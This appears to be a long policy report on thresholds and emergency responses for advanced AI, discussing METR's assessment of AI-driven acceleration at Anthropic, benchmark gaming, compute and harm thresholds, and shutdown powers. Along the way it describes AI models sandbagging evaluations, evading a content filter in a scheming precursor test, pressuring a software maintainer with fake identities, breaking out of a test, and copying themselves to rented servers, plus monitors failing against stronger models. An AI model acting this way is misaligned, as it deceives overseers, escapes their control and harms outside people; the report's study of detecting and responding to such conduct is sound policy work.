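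METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design can track improvement from one model to the next, but a single-task pilot is weak evidence about research as a whole, and it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

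### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and, if so, how much of that was due to AI. The data covered several stages of model training, the compute used, forecasts, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR called the access unprecedented, though it neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

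METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold increase in the index's growth rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is therefore fairly well supported, but the twofold estimate depends partly on METR's judgement.

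METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. A government that tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

A government that looked only at released models might have missed it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could be read as showing one jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the internal models makes that reading untenable. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

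METR's findings also update the research-automation row of RAND's table. The reported productivity gains now show up in how fast models improve. But AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is serious, since publishing an indicator of dangerous acceleration could add to the acceleration. But it would not apply to sharing the details with a government office that could keep them confidential.

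Anthropic's public account was less informative than its private one. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private account gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private account implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

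The best available indicator of AI research automation was therefore held by a company that a government might want to regulate. The company decided whether outsiders could see the data and what they could publish. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. A threshold for research automation will be of little use to a government with no right to obtain these measurements.

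### What "twice as fast" measures

Whoever drafts a threshold for a doubling in speed also has to specify whether it applies to AI progress or to researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

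Cotra treats AI capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates, *c* and *a*, add. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithmic growth has to rise from *a* to *c* + 2*a*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old rate. That is a factor of 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

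Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour increases, speeding up research two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase needed by now at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

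The model is crude, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. But it explains how one company could report both a twofold and a tenfold acceleration without contradiction. Anthropic could already be well past a threshold of "a threefold speed-up from AI" or still short of it, depending on which quantity the law uses.

### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations come closest to what RAND's rule requires for security policy, because they test for a specific dangerous ability and can be run before release. But as the weapons-adviser example showed, passing an easy test is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

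Under sensitive capabilities, RAND's table describes models as limited in what they can do on their own, which already looks dated. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reports that in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A single episode can't show how reliably a model does such things, which a government would want to know before tying a response to the result. It does show that evaluations of autonomous agents can affect people outside the test.

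### How measurements become corrupted

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. AI benchmarks often have this problem. For example, test questions can leak into a model's training data (contamination). In one study cited by Sarma and colleagues, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before.

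Developers can also choose what to report. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Developers often report benchmark results obtained with non-standard prompts, and outsiders who rerun the tests often get substantially lower scores.

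All of these practices make models look better, which helps developers attract customers and investors. Once a high score brings restrictions, a developer has an incentive to make its models look worse. It could test a model with weak prompts, give it too little time, or train it to do badly on the specific test. Past inflated scores are weak evidence of how often developers would do this, since few scores have carried a legal penalty so far.

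A model might also score lower on a test than it is able to, without anyone at the company intending it. If the test measured a dangerous capability, the model's score could stay below a threshold it should have crossed, and the company might not know.

### What independent evaluators can correct

Independent evaluators can fix some of these problems fairly easily by keeping test questions secret, replacing them regularly, and running every model under the same conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that are refreshed monthly or generate new questions each time, with funding from outside the companies. They also recommend checking several imperfect indicators against one another more than once a year, in case progress becomes too fast for annual reviews.

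Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, but evaluators can look for it in a model's written reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately, and it also caught many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions to reduce the risk of misleading results. Both checks need the company's cooperation, and the first works only if a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. In later experiments by METR (2026), one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a hidden task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a monitor that works today may fail against a stronger model.

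An outside evaluator's independence is limited when companies can choose whether to give it access. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

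Legal access would remove part of this dependence, but officials would still have to interpret what they saw. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

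## Where to set a threshold

Once a government has chosen an indicator, it has to decide what value should trigger a response. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American banks, which face stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve once they have at least $250 billion in assets. For AI, the threshold could apply to an input such as training compute, to a capability, to the amount of harm done, or to the speed at which AI is improving. Training compute becomes known before a model exists, capabilities once there is a model to test, and most harm only after release.

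### Compute thresholds in law

Most AI thresholds in law use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶, as do New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have used a training cost of $100 million. Crossing the EU's threshold now has serious consequences, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

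The EU's threshold has become outdated quickly. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably exceeded it and 22 more that might have. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

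The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also likely to cover a growing number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above it. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030.

These counts are a reason to raise the thresholds, but progress in algorithms is a reason to lower them, because the same capability takes less compute each year. A single threshold can't keep identifying both the most advanced models and the models that reach a fixed level of danger, because it would have to rise over time for the first purpose and fall for the second.

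Training compute also leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable. Developers now use more compute while a model answers a question, and they train small models on the output of large ones. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check. When Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Better estimates need details such as the size of the model and its training data, which companies increasingly withhold, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

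The California report concludes that training compute works best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's benchmark results and number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that falls below the compute threshold.

### Thresholds for capability, harm and speed

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger. When *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) appeared, three leading companies used such thresholds and regulators did not. The weapons adviser described earlier is one of six capability thresholds that Karnofsky proposed. The AI Act does mention "high-impact capabilities", and requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has or will have them. But Pistillo and Stix (2024) found in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*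 that the law left open much of what developers should report.

SB 53 contains the clearest thresholds for harm. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. A court could apply these figures fairly easily. But a response triggered by casualties can't prevent the casualties that trigger it, and many serious incidents would never meet either threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

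A threshold can also apply to the speed of progress. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a Capability Surge Index modelled on banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta multiplies the effective training compute of each model a company uses internally by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would count as 4 × 10²⁵. The index tracks how fast the total of these figures is growing across the most important companies, along with benchmark trends and any dangerous capabilities found in tests.

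A surge in the index would be a reassessment trigger. Regulators would have to decide publicly, and give reasons, whether to tighten the rules, as banking regulators do when credit grows unusually fast relative to the economy. One weakness is that both scores are relative to the highest in the industry. If every company's models became more autonomous at the same pace, the autonomy scores would stay the same and the total would not reflect the added danger.

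### The cost of being wrong

Wherever officials put a threshold, they will sometimes act against a harmless model or fail to act against a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything officials know. Acting needlessly costs *C*, for example because a useful product arrives late. Acting against a dangerous model avoids harm *H*, after subtracting the cost of the response. Acting is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

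*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If the harm avoided is nine times the harm done by a needless response, officials should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, or 1% if the harm avoided is 99 times as great.

A model flagged by a fairly accurate test can still be more likely to be harmless than dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 80 of the 170 flagged models, or about 47%, are dangerous. Of the 830 models that pass, 20, or about 2.4%, are dangerous.

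With these figures, the formula implies that officials should act on an alarm if *H* is more than 1.125 times *C* (90/80). If *H* is more than 40.5 times *C* (810/20), they should act even when the test finds nothing. The test is worth running only if *H* lies between those two values, because otherwise the result can't change their decision. If a catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than a needless response, officials could rely on a clean result only if the test missed far fewer dangerous models.

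Officials can catch more dangerous models by lowering the threshold. Suppose this raises the detection rate from 80% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The same 1,000 models would then produce 15 more real alarms and 180 more false ones, so the lower threshold is better only if *H* is more than 12 times *C*.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag 64 of the 80 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms will be real. But one test or the other will have missed 36 of the 100 dangerous models. The first filter should therefore miss very little, even if most of the models it flags are harmless. A compute threshold can serve as that filter only if it is low enough to include small models trained efficiently.

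These quantities are all hard to estimate. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 10%, and people who disagree about *H* by a factor of 100 will want very different thresholds. Writing down the formula makes it easier to see whether they disagree about the danger, the test or the cost of acting, though it won't settle the disagreement.

### Leaving enough time to respond

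A threshold also has to leave time for the response to take effect. Suppose an indicator doubles every *T* months and the response takes *L* months, including the time needed to notice that the indicator has crossed the threshold. The indicator will double *L*/*T* times while officials prepare. If danger begins at level *D*, the latest safe threshold is therefore:

*D* × 2^(−*L*/*T*)

A threshold could be set on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose danger begins at 160 hours and the response takes 14 months. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has shown that any particular time horizon is dangerous. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it will double twice during the response, so the threshold should be 40 hours. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it will double four times, so the threshold should be 10 hours.

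If planners misjudge the growth rate, the response can be ready too late or too early. If they set the threshold at 40 hours because they expect a doubling time of 7 months, but the true figure is 3.5, the horizon will reach 160 hours after only 7 months and 640 hours by the time the response is ready. If they set it at 10 hours because they expect a doubling time of 3.5 months, but the true figure is 7, the response will be ready 14 months early. When the harm is much greater than the burden of acting, it is better to be early than late.

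Measurement error makes this worse. METR's 12-hour estimate from early 2026 was just past the 10-hour threshold, but its confidence interval was so wide that the model might have been below that threshold or well above the 40-hour one. A law could specify which end of the interval counts. Using the upper end would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

Setting a threshold early also means acting on weaker evidence. When an indicator is at a sixteenth of the danger level, progress might still slow down before the indicator reaches that level. A government can therefore attach less burdensome responses to early thresholds and more burdensome ones to later thresholds. Drafting rules and training inspectors take few resources, so they are worth doing even if danger is unlikely. Blocking a major release imposes a much greater burden and calls for stronger evidence.

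The cheap preparation also shortens the lead time for the expensive response. If it cuts that time from 14 months to 3.5, the threshold for the expensive response can move from 10 hours to 80 at the faster growth rate. Officials could then wait until models were much closer to the danger level, when they would know more about whether the danger was real.

### Precursory capabilities

Many dangerous capabilities don't have a convenient scale like the time horizon. An alternative is to watch for simpler skills that the dangerous capability depends on. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, call these "precursory capabilities". They compare them to the skills of a thief breaking into a vault, who has to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires good hand-eye coordination.

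The idea comes from the event trees that engineers use to analyse nuclear accidents. Pistillo and Stix would arrange the precursors in zones leading up to a "red line". Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. A model can't reason about undermining human oversight until it can reason about people's ability to affect it. The ability to deceive evaluators despite strong oversight is much nearer the red line. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it in internal tests. The AI Act's two-week notice is instead triggered by the high-impact capability itself, which Pistillo and Stix consider too late.

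Others have suggested similar early thresholds. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line", below which models need only basic testing. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends that companies use precursors as more detailed tripwires in their safety policies.

In theory, a test for a necessary precursor should never miss a dangerous model, but it will produce many false alarms because a model can have the precursor without being dangerous. In practice, the tests can also miss dangerous models. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research checked its own tests on 22 models, running each test 100 times per model.

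The precursor tests, designed in May 2024, measured whether models could reason about themselves and about what other people know. In one, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, notice that a filter was blocking it, and remove the word from the filter's list. Apollo compared the results with later tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovered that its goal conflicted with its developers' or users' goals.

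The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores poorly. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Many possible thresholds would have missed models that later did well at scheming. Apollo thinks the hard precursor tests depended too much on a single unexpected insight, such as realising that something was changing the model's own output. The scheming tests were also imperfect because they partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, not just whether it could.

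The study is small and informal, and other precursor tests might do better. Apollo still judged the tests' reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible. A government that follows this advice will get more reliable warnings but less time to act on them.

### Ten incidents and four ways to miss harm

Thresholds based on harm can fail even after the harm has occurred. To investigate this, Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real or alleged incidents. They took the criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and aviation. The criteria cover AI's role in causing the incident, whether the rules cover it, whether it resembles earlier incidents, how severe and irreversible the harm is,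 and whether it could spread across borders. Near misses also count, and a few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, require escalation even if nobody has yet been hurt.

For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied some details to see when the answers would change.

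| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-linked hacking with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

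The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. The three discarded cases may still have been harmful. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved in the ricin plot, the military systems were out of scope, and AI was a possible means of detecting the school shooting but not a cause of it.

The deepfakes and psychological harm escalated only because the researchers grouped many small cases together. Even then, neither reached the "severe" level in any category of harm on their numerical scale, so judgement must have played a part. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different conclusions, and ten incidents are too few to estimate how often such criteria fail.

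Gomez and colleagues also identify four patterns that cause existing laws to miss harm. One is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger is already clear. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the developer may never find out what the thief did with the weights. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

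A threshold can miss a large harm if every incident is judged separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but each image on its own might rate as a minor or moderate harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, requires companies to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

Laws also use definitions that are hard to test. The AI Act counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer would first have to work out which laws apply and what a breach would look like in its data. SB 53's casualty and damage figures are much easier to test but exclude moderately severe incidents. DORA uses several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption.

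In the remaining pattern, the threshold is based on separate events but the harm is continuous, as with the psychological harm in the stress test. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no clear beginning or end, and it occurs in many countries at once. If it counts as an incident, the threshold is crossed all the time and soon becomes meaningless, but if it doesn't, officials have no trigger for dealing with it.

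### Tolerance bands for continuous harm

Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never stops completely. They monitor their losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose that an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm from AI should likewise trigger a response. In a hypothetical case, a regulator might investigate if the share of users with these risk factors rose from 0.07% to 0.09% and stayed there for four weeks.

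This would require companies to measure the same thing and keep measuring it. OpenAI's figure concerns mental health, whereas Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with it. Both published one-off studies, but regulators would need regular data to establish a baseline. Companies hold most of this data and have little incentive to report bad news, which is why Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting.

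Tolerance bands also have problems. Some of the 500,000 people would have been ill even without ChatGPT, and the percentage could change because different people started using it. The regulator should therefore investigate a crossing before imposing any penalty. A baseline can also make the current level of harm seem acceptable. If the regulator resets the baseline every year, harm can grow by slightly less than the tolerance each year without triggering a response. And if the number of users doubles while the percentage stays constant, the number of people affected also doubles. A regulator could avoid the last two problems by adding fixed ceilings on both the percentage and the number of people.

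### Fixed lines and moving lines

A fixed threshold gives companies a number to stay below. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, give up very little capability and avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish the two runs. Mehta also worries that companies might do the opposite and hurry to reach a milestone before stricter rules arrive, or hide that they have reached it.

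Mehta would tighten requirements when the industry's capabilities surge and loosen them when progress slows. Companies would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. Mehta also argues that rules that visibly relax during quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

But moving thresholds make it harder for companies to know what rules they will face. A developer may commit to a large training run months before the run finishes, and can't prepare safeguards for a requirement it doesn't know about. Bertuzzi describes the same tension between adaptability and legal predictability in the AI Act. Publishing the formula in advance would help companies prepare for new requirements, but also help them plan ways to avoid them. An industry-wide index would also let a company that speeds up keep all the benefit of its own progress while its competitors share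 the burden of stricter rules.

Relaxing the rules when progress slows could also be dangerous. If progress stopped just after models became able to help with biological weapons, the index would fall while the models remained just as dangerous. Mehta's plan includes separate requirements for each model and would tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a capability threshold declared in advance. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on fixed thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities.

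Moving the threshold does not stop companies from manipulating the measurement. Banks, for example, made their assets look safer by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta suggests similar protections for AI, including standard scoring rules, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

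Dividing obligations into smaller steps would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold, because crossing each one would add only a modest burden. A government could also publish a schedule of future compute thresholds so that companies can plan for them, and provide a way to revise it. There is less reason to move capability thresholds with the industry. A model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon doesn't become safer because competing models can do it too, so the threshold should rise only if defences against such weapons improve.

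## Which responses to prepare and who may carry them out

A threshold is useful only if someone is ready to act when it is crossed. A complete response has six parts: the action, the official who takes it, the legal power to take it, the people and equipment it requires, a time limit, and a condition for ending it. A plan to "restrict the model if it passes the test" includes only a vaguely defined action.

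### Stopping a copy on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a model copying itself to rented cloud computers, a scenario that shows why the other parts matter. Suppose a government's threshold is a confirmed copy running outside the developer's control, and a developer reports one on a Friday night.

The obvious action is to switch the copy off. The developer can shut down the original, but it has no access to the servers running the copy. The cloud company has access but sees only a customer who pays on time, so somebody has to tell it which account to close. By then the copy may have rented more servers from another company abroad. Switching it off therefore means tracing it, getting several cloud companies to act at about the same time, and asking at least one foreign government for help.

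It isn't obvious who should take charge. A cybersecurity agency might treat the episode as a hack, while the police might treat the rented account as fraud. A government AI institute would probably understand the model best, but Britain's, for example, is not a regulator. Whoever leads will need a law that covers cloud companies as well as AI developers, technicians who can recognise the model's activity from outside, and contacts who can be reached at weekends. The time limit has to be in hours, because a copy that has rented one server can go on to rent more.

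The condition for ending the response is the hardest part to write. Officials can't easily prove that no copy remains, and a single remaining copy could start the process again, but they also can't search every cloud customer's account indefinitely. One possible rule would let the emergency order lapse after 30 days unless a court renews it, while routine monitoring continues.

### From reporting to international limits

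Few thresholds call for anything as drastic as a shutdown. A government can prepare a range of responses, with the milder ones for earlier thresholds.

| Response | What it involves | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers tell officials about incidents and test results | An office that can interpret the reports and act on them |
| Outside testing | Examiners check models and safeguards | Legal access, secure facilities, qualified examiners |
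| Security requirements | Developers protect model weights from theft | An agreed standard and people to inspect against it |
| Limits on release | Developers withhold a model or offer it only to vetted customers | A power that applies before release |
| Limits on internal use | Developers restrict what their own staff and AI agents do with a model | Inspectors with access to the company's systems |
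| Suspension of training | Developers stop a training run | A way to distinguish training from other computing |
| International measures | Several countries apply the same limits | A draft agreement and ways to verify compliance |

Reporting is the least burdensome of these for developers, and several laws require it. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026 and the EU since August 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that each of these laws assumes the recipient of a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. Otherwise, reporting only gives the government a better record of what went wrong.

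In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that government set binding standards, do most of the outside testing itself, and accredit private verifiers to help. Developers would choose some of their verifiers, but government would eventually assign one for each area of risk. That would be better than letting developers choose all of them, because a verifier that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

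*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American agencies publish, within six months, a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would follow the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. It resembles the middle of a policy decision tree because it pairs thresholds with responses in advance. Examiners would have to reclassify AI models more often than biologists reclassify viruses, because a model can become more capable after its release if users give it better tools, whereas a pathogen's properties are fairly stable.

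Limits on release work best for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw access later. For an open-weight model, the limits have to come before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterward.

Blocking a model's release can also backfire if the developer can still use the model internally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses itself and those available to everyone else, giving the company a great deal of power. A block on release alone would widen this gap further, and the company could keep using the model to build its successor. If the danger lies in AI research automation, the response therefore has to cover internal use from the start.

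### Which capabilities a government needs most

A government that wrote out a complete response for every branch would have a long list of things it must be able to do. In their August 2026 pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out which of these matter most. They defined a capability as a function applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed model, and listed 65 of them.

They then compare these with their scenarios, which combine three yes-or-no axes for each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself.

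For each capability in each scenario, the researchers asked whether the scenario created a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated, on three-point scales, how much it would help and how much it would harm others. Keeping these answers separate lets governments with different priorities use the same ratings. One government might want the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without causing severe harm, while another might care only about those that could decide the outcome of a crisis.

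Coordination seems useful in almost any crisis but rarely enough to end one. Mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these decision rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed model.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far were indispensable at once, so a gap in any one could defeat the whole response. If a government had a 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right, and the chances were independent, it would get all of them right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). To reach 90% overall, it would need to be more than 99% reliable at each. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, since a well-run government is likely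 to do many of these things well.

These results are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were the researchers rather than a panel of experts. No government has dealt with a crisis like the worst ones in the collection, so ratings of what would work are informed guesses. The study also assumes a generically competent government and doesn't measure what any real one can do. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, and the figure of 12 out of 13 deserves the same caution.

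The advice on coordination is easier to accept because following it takes little effort. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. They cite a finding by Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, that the networks used in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic took shape during those crises rather than before them.

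### Emergency powers

In November 2026, politicians in London, Sacramento and Washington were considering powers to stop a dangerous model. None of the proposals had become law, and each left important parts of the response undecided.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also identified weak controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that a company will show it a new model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

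The first gap the committee lists is that the government has not defined acceptable harm or set thresholds for risk. Until it does, a power to halt deployment would have no agreed trigger. The committee argues that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than companies or technical experts. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could stop a foreign company from selling a model to British customers, but would find it much harder to stop the company from training it.

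California published its recommendations on the same day. They resulted from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September after AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols and people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified in advance. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

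The trigger for a shutdown is "an emergency", which the announcement doesn't tie to any measurement. A casualty figure like the one in SB 53 would come too late, and a court might not accept a capability result as proof of an emergency unless the law specified that it counts.

California's report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Under a literal reading, the cap would not yet apply even to Anthropic, where METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training. A company could also stay outside the cap by having an employee approve each step. A cap on how much of the research AI does, or on how fast models improve, would take effect earlier but would be harder to measure.

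The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

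Under the bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to comply.

The bill's coverage has gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Even a very dangerous model might be exempt in its first months on the market because it had no revenue the year before. The bill also excludes systems that aren't offered to third parties and incidents that occur during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach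 that preceded it by days, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked another company.

Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if a model is copying itself. An order to the developer would not reach copies on other companies' servers.

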